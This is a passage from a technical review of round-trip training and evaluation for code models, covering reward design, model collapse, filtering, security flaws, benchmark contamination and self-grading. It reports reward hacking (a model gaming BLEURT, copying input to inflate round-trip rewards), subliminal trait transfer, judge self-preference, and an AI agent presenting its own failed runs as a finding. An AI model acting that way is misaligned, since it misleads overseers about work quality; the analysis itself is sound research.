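When a task has molecules at both ends, the model can return its input unchanged, and the frozen copy can then recover it easily. Kong and colleagues saw this mainly in retrosynthesis. Their format check uses chemistry software to require several distinct, valid molecules, which a copy of a single product doesn't satisfy. They report the following shares of exactly correct answers for ChemDFM:

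| Task | With format reward | Without format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule from description | 55.3% | 55.0% |
| Product from starting materials | 60.1% | 59.7% |
| Retrosynthesis | 32.3% | 15.7% |

The drop in retrosynthesis accuracy from 32.3% to 15.7% without the format reward may not be a fair comparison. The 32.3% matches a run in which ChemDFM also learned from the correct answers. When it trained without those answers, it scored only 15.1% even with the format reward. Kong and colleagues don't say which kind of run produced the 15.7%. If that run didn't use the answers, the format reward made almost no difference to accuracy.

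They argue that copying is less of a threat when a task translates between text and molecules, because the frozen model assigns a low probability to the original when it is given a molecule instead of a description. This protection may be weaker for code. Programmers often put snippets of code in comments and docstrings, so a regenerator may not assign a low probability to the original when the description contains copied code.

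The frozen copy does keep the two directions from developing a new private convention together while one of them is training, because it can only reward outputs that the starting model could already interpret. BatCoder updates both directions at once, so if its describer began to use "median" for the lower middle value, its regenerator could learn to interpret the word the same way. Kong and colleagues suggest that their method could also help models translate old programs into newer languages, but they haven't tested it on code.

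### When the reward rises and quality falls

A penalty for drift doesn't by itself stop a model from exploiting its reward. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained models to translate from English into another language and back. Their main reward measured how many short sequences of characters and words the final English text shared with the original. With this reward, translations from English into all six tested languages improved.

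They also tried BLEURT, a neural network that scores how similar two sentences are, as the reward for the smaller of their two models. The model quickly learned to get high BLEURT scores while its translations into Central Aymara, an indigenous language of the Andes, collapsed. They list a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 in their settings, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent this.

BatCoder's graph similarity measure is a fixed formula, so it has no hidden neural-network quirks for a model to exploit. But even a perfect equivalence check would reward a model for copying the code into its description, because the reconstructed code would match the original.

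Checking the intermediate text is therefore a useful precaution. Attia and Fikri used separate language models to measure the fluency of their translations before and after training, and fluency improved in five of the six languages. For BatCoder, researchers could track how much of each description repeats the code. They could also remove any copied lines and ask people to write the function from the rest of the description.

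## When generated code and descriptions return to training

Round-trip methods such as BatCoder take their starting programs from public code. Models now write a growing share of that code, so a new model can train on programs that an older model wrote. The possible harm depends on how large that share is and on whether human-written code stays in the training data.

### How much public code is machine-written

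In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used a kind of round trip to make a well-known estimate. They wanted to train a classifier on human and AI code that did the same jobs, so that it would learn differences in style rather than subject. They started with 4,000 functions written by people. One model described each function, including its input and output, and a second model wrote a new Python function from the description. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. They kept the two roles separate because they thought a single model would tie the new code too closely to the original. They don't describe testing whether the two functions behave alike, but this matters less here because the classifier only has to learn how models write.

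They then fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a small model that reads both the text of a function and the flow of data between its variables. On functions held back from training, the model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.964, so it scores a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one about 96% of the time.

Daniotti and colleagues ran the classifier on 31 million functions from changes that people made to Python projects on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. They counted a function only if a change had touched more than 80% of its lines. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the functions from US contributors. The estimates were 24.3% for Germany, 23.2% for France, 21.6% for India, 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. In the US, people who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

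These figures include a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Let y be the true share of AI functions, t the share of AI functions that the classifier catches, and f the share of human functions that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is then d = y·t + (1 − y)·f, which gives:

y = (d − f) / (t − f)

In an invented example, suppose the classifier flags 35% of all functions, catches 90% of the AI ones and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. The estimate is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or about 31%. But t and f come from the researchers' own examples and may differ for real code. If the classifier catches only 70% of the AI functions on GitHub, the true share is 42%. If it instead wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, the true share is 21%.

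The classifier could overestimate or underestimate the share of AI code. Nearly all its human examples date from 2018, and the only later ones come from the small HumanEval benchmark and a multilingual version of it. If programmers have changed their habits since then, the classifier could mistake newer human code for AI code. This effect is probably small, because the estimated share was about zero in 2020 and jumped soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, whereas human habits would change gradually. All the AI examples are unedited output from three OpenAI models, but programmers also use other companies' models and often edit the output, which makes AI code harder to detect.

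In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) studied how well such detectors work on unfamiliar code. They collected more than a million samples from people and 43 models. Some of the human code came without instructions, so they adapted InverseCoder's approach. A model wrote a summary and step-by-step instructions for each piece of code, and other models wrote new code from those instructions. They also generated code without starting from human code, by inventing profiles of programmers and tasks those programmers might have. They argue that AI code derived from human code is the easiest kind for a detector to learn, so a detector trained only on that kind may do worse in practice. Daniotti and colleagues used only this kind of AI code to train their classifier.

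GPTSniffer, an earlier detector similar to the Daniotti classifier, averaged a weighted F1 score of only 52 out of 100 across programming languages on the Droid data, and 97 after fine-tuning on that data. Weighted F1 accounts for both missed AI code and false alarms. A detector that Orel and colleagues trained only on general-purpose code scored 99 on such code but 54 on solutions to programming contests. Daniotti and colleagues trained and used their classifier mostly on the same kind of code, which should have helped. But nobody can fully check the labels on recent code. Orel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "human" samples may come from AI tools, and they removed the samples a detector was least certain about.

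Two large studies identify AI-generated code by the labels that programmers or their tools leave behind, rather than by classifiers. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found 302,600 changes in about 6,300 GitHub projects whose records name an AI tool as an author. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and found 19,816 files up to the end of 2025. Labels are more reliable than classifiers, but most AI-generated code may have none, so this method can't measure what share of all code is machine-written.

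Mao and colleagues compared the labeled code with human code of similar length from the same projects, written before the first labeled AI code appeared there. Across more than 50 measures, the differences were much smaller than laboratory studies had found. The researchers suggest that developers use AI carefully in real projects. If AI code that people have selected and edited closely resembles human code, a classifier trained on raw output probably misses some of it, and the 30% estimate may be too low.

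That estimate is also two years old. The share was still rising at the end of 2024, and coding agents that make whole changes by themselves have since become common. In one public project, a compiler from Anthropic, Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in a few weeks. The current share is very likely higher, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for 2026.

### How rare patterns disappear

Training models repeatedly on the output of earlier models can cause model collapse, a loss of quality and of rare patterns. Random sampling is enough to start it. Suppose that one function in a thousand has some unusual feature, such as returning the lower of two middle values. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 functions to train its successor. The probability that none of them has the feature is:

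(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A successor model trained only on those functions can't recover the feature, because its data contains no examples of it. But a feature found in one function in ten will almost never disappear this way.

Even if the rare feature survives the first generation, it can disappear in a later one. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its 1,000 training samples, the probability that the feature is gone rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

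Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). They observed the effect in simple statistical models, in a variational autoencoder (a type of neural network), and in the language model OPT. Rare events disappeared first, and later generations drifted away from the original data. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) list two causes besides random sampling: a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the model could represent.

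Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved that collapse is unavoidable in a simplified language model if each generation trains only on the previous one's output. Their model predicts the next token from how often each token appeared in that position in its training data. A token whose frequency reaches zero can never come back, so tokens drop out until only one is left. The chance that a particular token is the last one equals its original probability, so common tokens are more likely to remain.

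Their result also shows how fast variety declines. Let D be the probability that two random predictions differ, and n the number of training samples in each generation. After m generations, the expected value is:

D_m = (1 − 1/n)^m · D₀

With n = 1,000, variety by this measure falls by only 1% in ten generations, but a one-in-a-thousand feature has an 84% chance of being gone by then. A model can therefore lose many rare patterns while its overall variety hardly changes, and a benchmark of common tasks might not reveal the loss. With n = 10, variety falls by 65% in ten generations. Such a small n is realistic for unusual contexts, because n counts only the samples for one context, and even a huge dataset may contain few examples of a rarely used library.

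### Keeping the original data

In these examples, each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but developers can keep the earlier data instead. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded to the early results with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, which found that models avoided collapse when the original data stayed in the training set and each generation's output was added to it.

This works because of how random errors add up. When new data replace old, every generation adds about the same amount of random variation to a pattern's frequency, so after m generations the total is about m times the first amount. When data accumulate in equal batches, the m-th batch is only 1/m of the total and adds only 1/m² as much variation:

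1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

The total never reaches 1.65 times the variation in the original sample, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for linear regression, a method of fitting a line to data. A pattern in the original data also can't disappear completely from the training set, though it may become a tiny part of it.

The limit applies only to random errors. If every model slightly favors the textbook version of a function, each new batch pushes the total in the same direction. The shifts add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows slowly but without limit. Models may well have such a bias, since they tend to choose common solutions. A low sampling temperature can add to it because, as Xie and Hu point out, it removes rare outputs. Regenerators often run at low temperatures, as in the RTC experiments.

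The balance between human and generated data therefore still matters. Seddik and colleagues also analyzed a case in which every generation trains on the original data plus output from the latest model. They conclude that the generated part should be considerably smaller than the original. Xie and Hu describe proposals to watermark generated data with hidden statistical signals so that developers can filter it out later. Developers could instead filter with a detector, but they would keep some AI code and discard some unusual human code.

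Adding new human-written data also becomes harder. Code from before 2021 is almost entirely human-written, but it doesn't cover newer libraries and languages. Code that does cover them was written while AI tools were spreading.

### Ten generations without a filter

Two sets of experiments have tested repeated training on code. The first is a case study in *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of common mistakes in security research. In 10 of the 72 papers reviewed, researchers trained models on model-written data, and none of those 10 papers discussed the risk of collapse.

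In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, on 50,000 Python samples. The model then generated a new dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They continued for ten generations, training each model only on the previous one's output. To track the changes, they measured the perplexity of each generation's code under the first fine-tuned model. Average perplexity rose steadily, meaning the code became less and less predictable to that model. The spread of perplexity also grew.

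The rise in perplexity shows that the output drifted, but it doesn't show how much worse the code became, because the researchers didn't run it. The rise fits better with errors building up from one generation to the next than with a loss of rare features. If the code had only become more typical, perplexity should have fallen.

Evertz and colleagues call the original 50,000 samples real data, but another model, StarCoder2, wrote them, and its developers kept only code that ran successfully. The experiment therefore began with code already one generation away from human programmers. That doesn't affect the measured drift, but the experiment didn't measure how the first step away from human code compares with the later ones.

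### Five rounds with different filters

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran a larger study and measured test results. They took four small models from 2022 to 2024 and put each through five rounds. In every round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on these for 3,000 steps. They compared five conditions:

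- No filter.
- The code has to compile, which for Python mainly means that its syntax is valid.
- The code has to be at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive.
- The model keeps the quarter of its programs that it finds most predictable.
- The model judges each program "good" or "bad", and the quarter with the highest scores is kept.

The last two filters depend on the model that wrote the code. The final filter's score is log P(good) − log P(bad), where P is the probability the model gives each word.

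The table shows pass@1 before the first round and after the fifth. For each model, the last column uses the better of the two self-scoring filters on HumanEval+, which was the good-or-bad judgment for the first three models and predictability for Code Llama.

| Model | Benchmark | Start | No filter | Must compile | Self-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | HumanEval+ | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
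| SantaCoder 1.1B | MBPP+ | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2 3B | HumanEval+ | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | MBPP+ | 49.2% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | HumanEval+ | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | MBPP+ | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Code Llama 7B | HumanEval+ | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| Code Llama 7B | MBPP+ | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 17.5% |

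Every model got much worse in every condition. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to zero on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of contest problems. None of the filters was consistently best, and on MBPP+ two of the four models did better without a filter than with either alternative in the table.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs a check from outside the model. They support this with a theorem about filters. If p is the probability that the model writes program c for prompt x, and r is the probability that the filter accepts it, the next model trains on programs with these probabilities:

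q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the overall rate at which the filter accepts the model's output for that prompt. If the filter is equally likely to accept everything the model tends to write, r equals Z, the two cancel, and q = p, so the filter has no effect. This could happen when a model judges its own code, if it comes to rate all its typical output equally highly.

The theorem is correct, but the experiments don't clearly show the failure it describes. The good-or-bad filter always keeps the top-scoring quarter, so it can't accept everything even if all the scores rise. It would become useless only if its ranking became unrelated to quality. The paper calls this filter the clearest case of failure, yet it gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models.

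The outside checks were also weak, because none of the filters ran unit tests. In an analysis of 500 SantaCoder programs, 88.2% of those written after one round with the compile filter passed an execution check, compared with 55.4% without the filter. But the check also passed programs that stopped because a library was missing. Only 12.0% with the filter and 6.2% without it ran without any error, and a program that runs without error can still be wrong. The study therefore provides little evidence about filters that test what code does, such as a full round trip.

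### Was it model collapse?

Much of the damage in this study occurred in the first round, too early for the gradual loss of rare patterns to explain it. With the compile filter, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 37.2% to 12.2% in the first round and by only another 2.4 points over the next four. Its score on MBPP+ fell from 58.2% to 4.5% in the first round, then recovered to 12.7%.

The intensity of the training may have caused much of this damage. The average training loss was around 0.05 in most runs, which means the models gave each correct token a probability of about 95%. This suggests that they had largely memorized their 5,000 programs. Training so intensively on such a small set can damage a model whether people or models wrote the examples. Training the same models on 5,000 human-written programs with the same settings would separate this effect from the effect of generated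 data, but the paper doesn't report such a control.

Song and colleagues tested whether a small amount of fresh, verified data would help. After five rounds, a model trained with 5% fresh data and a filter kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the filter alone and 36% with neither. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because almost all the data were still generated and each round's data still replaced the previous round's. It suggests that a few good examples can't make up for a poor training set.

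The scores are too noisy for the order of those three results to mean much, though. The paper reports sampling 200 programs per problem, but all its published HumanEval+ scores match whole numbers of problems out of 164, as if the models had made a single attempt at each. SantaCoder's 10.4% and 7.3%, for example, correspond to 17 and 12 problems. Results were also unstable in another experiment, where the researchers randomly reversed some of the compile filter's decisions. With no reversals, the model kept 23% of its starting HumanEval score. It kept only 4% when 5% of the decisions were reversed, but 26% when 20% were reversed.

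The two studies show that small models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on only their own code. The studies are much weaker evidence about large models that train on a mixture of human code, tested output and data from other models. Developers often use such mixtures. The fine-tuning results with Magicoder and QiMeng-CodeV-R1 show that a model can improve from them, but those results came from single rounds of fine-tuning with a stronger teacher or a reliable test.

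### What a round-trip filter does to variety

A round-trip filter would reject many errors that a compile check misses, which should slow the deterioration caused by each generation of models copying the last one's mistakes. Neither of the studies above used such a filter.

However, the filter also favors code that the model can already regenerate. In the formula for q, r becomes the probability that a program survives the round trip, and this is higher for typical programs than for unusual ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of the median functions in a dataset return the textbook median and 10% return the lower middle value. The textbook version passes the round trip 95% of the time, and the lower median passes 40% of the time because the description often leaves out the unusual detail. Suppose also that each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on:

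| Round of filtering | Share of lower medians in the training data |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10% |
| After one round | 4.5% |
| After two rounds | 1.9% |
| After three rounds | 0.8% |

The filter passed only correct programs, but it removed most of the lower-median ones. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the filter causes this loss, not chance. The loss could also speed up, because a model trained on fewer lower medians will probably be worse at describing and regenerating them, so their pass rate may fall below 40%.

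The loss compounds only if each round filters the previous model's output. A project that returns to the same human code each round, and filters it once, would stay at 4.5%. Training pairs that keep the original code also keep its unusual details, whereas regenerated code may be more typical.

The simplest remedy is to keep code when its description is at fault and have the describer try again with more detail. Developers can also keep a fixed share of human code that failed the round trip, or compare how common certain features are before and after filtering. Some failures come from faulty code, as with the empty divider module, so keeping all of them would bring errors back into the training data. No published experiments seem to measure this trade-off between correctness and variety over several generations of round-trip data.

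A round-trip reward such as BatCoder's has a similar effect without removing anything, because typical functions are easier to rebuild and so tend to receive higher rewards.

### Security flaws that pass the tests

Even a perfect equivalence check compares only what programs do on the inputs that matter to the check. Code can do its job and still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues give an example from a networking tool, in which GitHub Copilot wrote this kind of call:

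```python
subprocess.run("systemctl stop example.service", shell=True)
```

The option `shell=True` passes the whole text to the system's command line. If a later version inserts text from a user into the command, an attacker could add a second command of their own. A safer version passes the program and its arguments as a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["systemctl", "stop", "example.service"])
```

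Both versions stop the service, so "stops the service" might be a good description of either. A regenerator could write either version from that description, and the tests would accept both. A round trip can therefore remove or introduce the risky option without affecting the score. If insecure versions are common in the training data, the regenerator will probably write them more often.

Liu and colleagues measured how often AI tools add problems to real projects by running automatic code checkers on the files before and after each of their labeled changes. They found 484,366 distinct issues. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of the changes added at least one. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project, so they can end up in future training data.

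Most of these issues are not dangerous. About 89% are code smells, which are signs of untidy code that may be hard to maintain, and the rest are possible bugs and security flaws. People also write code with these problems, so the figures don't show that AI code is worse. The study by Mao and colleagues suggests that the differences between human and AI code are small overall, though differences in security varied between programming languages. The concern is that a filter based on tests accepts code with any of these flaws as training data.

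Some of these flaws are easy to catch with Semgrep, which Liu and colleagues used to find security problems. A developer could run it on every pair with little effort, but it won't find a flaw that depends on how the whole program works, such as a missing check of who is allowed to see a file.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A scanner can search for a known flaw, but Cloud and colleagues described a harder problem in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, by fine-tuning or prompting it, then had it generate data unrelated to owls. When they filtered this data and fine-tuned a student model on it, the student still began to prefer owls. According to Xie and Hu's review, the effect also occurred when the teacher's data consisted of code or written reasoning.

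The student picked up the teacher's trait only if both models came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about models that start from the same parameters. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its parameters slightly. Training the student to imitate the teacher, on any kind of data, tends to shift the student's parameters in the same direction, so the student picks up the trait too. The same data affects a student with different starting parameters differently, so that student wouldn't be expected to pick up the trait.

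This matters for round trips because a model often makes training data for a copy of itself. In Inverse-Instruct, for example, a fine-tuned model writes new descriptions, and the original base model trains on them. If the fine-tuned model had an unwanted trait, its descriptions might pass it on even if they were all accurate. A round trip wouldn't detect this, since the regenerated programs would still pass their tests. In QiMeng-CodeV-R1, by contrast, DeepSeek models wrote the data and a Qwen model trained on it, so traits shouldn't be passed on in this way.

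Using a teacher from a different model family is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against harmful content that any model could learn from. It also isn't known whether subliminal traits grow or fade over several generations, a question Xie and Hu list for further research. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so developers who train on generated code need to test the finished model's behavior as well as the data.

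## When generated data enters evaluation

A benchmark score is informative only if the model wasn't trained on the problems and its answers are graded independently. Generated code and descriptions can undermine both conditions. Training data can contain reworded benchmark problems, and a model can reproduce a public file it memorized or end up grading its own work.

### Benchmark problems in new words

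Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared text. An n-gram filter flags a training document if it shares n consecutive tokens with a benchmark problem.

A round trip can easily defeat such a filter. Suppose a public repository contains a solution to a HumanEval problem. The describer explains the solution in its own words, the regenerator writes it as different code, and the equivalence check confirms that both versions behave the same. The resulting training pair teaches the benchmark problem without repeating its text.

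Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found pairs like this in existing datasets. One of them matches a HumanEval problem with an item from CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated:

| | HumanEval | CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "sums numbers from 1 to n" | "summation of all numbers between 1 to n" |
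| Function name | `sum_to_n` | `sum_all_nums` |
| Method | `sum(range(n + 1))` | a loop that adds one number at a time |

The two items share at most about four tokens in a row, such as "1 to n" and the period after it, so a 10-gram filter misses the match. A filter strict enough to catch it would also flag a huge number of unrelated texts that contain "1 to n".

To see how much such rewordings could matter, Yang and colleagues trained two CodeLlama models on altered copies of HumanEval and then tested them on the original:

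| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| HumanEval reworded, in Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| HumanEval translated into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| HumanEval translated into five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval itself | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% at the time, so a 13-billion-parameter model could beat it after training on an altered version of the test. This is an extreme case, because the models trained on a version of every problem, but the team also found weaker contamination in ordinary datasets. CodeAlpaca contained rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%), and a sample of The Stack, a large collection of public code, contained rewordings of 31 (18.9%).

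They proposed a two-step filter. It first uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find the training items closest in meaning to each benchmark problem. GPT-4 then decides whether any of them is the same problem. This filter caught nearly all the reworded and translated HumanEval problems in a test where the 10-gram filter caught none, but the test was fairly easy because the non-matching pairs were random.

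### Measurements from 2026

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training. Gemini 3 Flash judged the closest matches, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the ones it accepted.

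They found at least one equivalent training item for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. For example, the benchmark's solution to an MBPP task to flatten a nested list keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the equivalent training item calls itself on each inner list. Filters from recent model releases removed few of the matches. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

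The share of problems with at least one match is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. In a hand-labeled sample, the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce at least one false match 99.7% of the time. The recheck should have removed many of these errors, but Spiesberger and colleagues are probably too confident when they call their figures lower bounds.

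The MBPP result is believable anyway, because any large collection of code will contain functions that flatten lists. Whether this counts as contamination is debatable. A model that has learned to flatten lists from ordinary code has a real skill, but its MBPP score is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar problems.

They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or reworded versions of half of MBPP, then tested it on both halves. Exact copies raised the score by 17 points on the half it had seen and 9 on the other half. Reworded versions raised it by 2 points on the half it had seen and 7 on the other. Scores on control benchmarks, such as HumanEval for MBPP, mostly didn't improve, so the model had apparently become better at MBPP's kind of problem and not at programming in general. A pipeline that paraphrases some of a benchmark's problems could therefore inflate the score on the rest.

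*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a group of open models from November of that year, still uses word matching. It reports a search of the models' data for 8-gram matches with 208 benchmarks. In the worst dataset, 0.026% of the documents matched. The paper states that this search can't find paraphrased or translated problems, so the low figure doesn't rule out the kind of leakage that round trips produce.

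This makes small gains on old benchmarks harder to trust. Inverse-Instruct, for example, solved four to six more HumanEval problems than its baselines. If its original training code included solutions to some HumanEval problems, writing new descriptions for that code would have trained the student further on those problems. There's no direct evidence that this happened, but a word filter couldn't rule it out.

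Code benchmarks come with tests, which allow one more check. A developer could rename `sum_all_nums` to `sum_to_n`, run HumanEval's tests on it, and flag the pair if it passes. Doing this for millions of functions would require matching their inputs automatically, and would also remove a lot of common code that nobody copied from a benchmark.

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

A model can also get an inflated round-trip score on a public repository if it has memorized the original files. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* takes its files from SWE-bench Verified because model developers commonly try to keep that benchmark out of their training data, although evidence from 2026 suggests that they often fail.

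In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the human fix or the exact task text for some of the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each of the 500 tasks, adapting the prompts over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix to a login function in the web framework Django after seeing one line of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recalled another Django task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

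OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI selected these examples by hand, so they don't show how often models remember a task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without giving it access to the repository, and people judged whether its answers contained details it hadn't yet received. Every model they tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

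The 18% figure is stronger evidence than the larger one, which includes cases where a model only named the right file or function. A model could sometimes do that from general knowledge of a famous library. Such knowledge is also a problem for a round-trip test, though, because the model can use it to supply details missing from a description.

Memory alone probably explains little of the file-level benchmark's scores. When Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the corrected files from the issue without any description, it passed only 8% of the tests on average. But a good description might also help the model remember details that the description leaves out, which this baseline wouldn't reveal.

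### Controlling for memory

Researchers can use private code as well as code newer than the training data, although private code makes results harder for others to check. New tasks can also have other faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probes found much less recall there, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Another approach is to disguise familiar code. Chen, Yang and colleagues did this in four ways:

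1. A model rewords the issue, and a second model checks that no requirement is missing.
2. New names replace the project's own names for files, classes and functions. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" everywhere else too.
3. Functions and classes appear in a different order.
4. A model rewrites the code near the bug without changing what it does. The new version has to pass the tests that passed before and fail the ones that expose the bug.

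With all four changes, pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The new names caused the largest drop. The disguised code could just have been harder to understand, so the researchers made the same changes to tasks that were newer than the models. On these newer tasks, pass@1 held up, although the models needed more steps. This is good evidence that part of the original score came from familiarity. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a similar result from an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models such as o3-mini did worse on issues from outside the benchmark.

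Round-trip tests need slightly different replacement names. A name like `LedgerSuite` could mislead the describing model into writing about accounting, so neutral names such as `Class1` would be safer. The scaffold and tests also need to use the new names, or correct code will fail.

Renaming removes useful information as well as familiar cues, so it helps to run the regenerator on both the original and the renamed file, with and without a description. In an invented example, the original file scores 60% with a description and 25% without one, while the renamed file scores 45% and 5%. Familiar names and memory together add 15 points to the score with a description. The description adds 35 points for the original file and 40 for the renamed one, so it is useful in both cases.

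Checking the regenerated code for recitation takes little effort but only catches exact recall. Researchers can also question the model about a file before the test, as OpenAI did, and exclude the file if the model can recite it.

### When a model grades its own work

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. To measure it, researchers need an independent standard of quality, because a model that always prefers its own answers isn't biased if they are the best. Tests can provide this standard for code. Researchers could collect pairs in which the judge's own program fails the tests and another model's program passes, then count how often the judge prefers its own.

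More capable models aren't necessarily fairer judges of their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

The bias could easily affect round-trip methods that use a model to check equivalence. In Patched RTC, for example, the model rates how similar two of its own answers are. It may overlook a mistake that both answers share, even though it isn't choosing between its own answer and another model's. A judge from another model family would help catch mistakes specific to one family.

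Running the code removes the need for a judge, but a model can still have an advantage when it reads its own descriptions. It may use words in a sense that other models don't share, as with the "median" convention discussed earlier, or it may include the details it tends to need and leave out the ones other models need.

### Crossing describers and regenerators

A crossed design can measure this advantage. Each describer writes descriptions of the same functions, and each regenerator then writes code from every set of descriptions, with the same prompts, length limits and tests. An invented example with two models shows how to read the results:

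| | Model A regenerates | Model B regenerates |
|---|---|---|
| Model A describes | 70% | 58% |
| Model B describes | 62% | 60% |

An ordinary round-trip test would produce only the 70% and the 60%, which show that A is 10 points better than B but not why. Averaging across each row gives 64% for A's descriptions and 61% for B's, so A is 3 points better at describing code. Averaging down each column gives 66% for A's code and 59% for B's, so A is 7 points better at writing code from descriptions.

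The advantage of reading one's own descriptions is the average of the same-model pairs minus the average of the mixed pairs:

(70 + 60) / 2 − (58 + 62) / 2 = 5 points

Each average includes both describers and both regenerators once, so a difference in general ability cancels out. A result of zero would suggest that the models regenerate code from each other's descriptions as well as from their own.

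The grid needs many functions. With 100 functions, the 5-point advantage would have a standard error of about 5 points if the four scores were independent, so it could easily be noise. With 500, the standard error would fall to about 2.2 points. Using the same functions in every cell should reduce it further.

Two models from one family may also share habits. Testing this requires a grid with at least two families of two models each, or 16 cells. Researchers can then compare pairs that use the same model in both roles, two models from one family, or models from different families. A row of human descriptions would show how the models compare with people, and a row with "TODO: Implement." would provide the baseline for forward lift.

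Dristi and Dwyer's study of code summaries contains part of such a grid, with 11 describers and three regenerators. The rankings are similar across regenerators, which is reassuring, but related models could still have a small advantage. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the regenerator, its own summaries beat Kimi K2.5's by only about a point, a lead that such an advantage could explain. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in both roles for its main results, so they can't show how well its descriptions work for other models.

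Even a large grid does not reveal misreadings that every model shares. Asking a few programmers to write code from a sample of the descriptions would help find them.

### One model in every role

The weakest evaluation is one where a single model writes the description, the regenerated code and the tests. Suppose the original function returns the lower middle value. The model describes it as returning the median, writes a new function that averages the two middle values, and adds this test:

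```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

The new function passes. The original returns 2 and would fail, but nobody ran it. The pass shows only that the model's code agrees with the model's own reading of the description.

Models can make the same kind of mistake when they interpret experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study but set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

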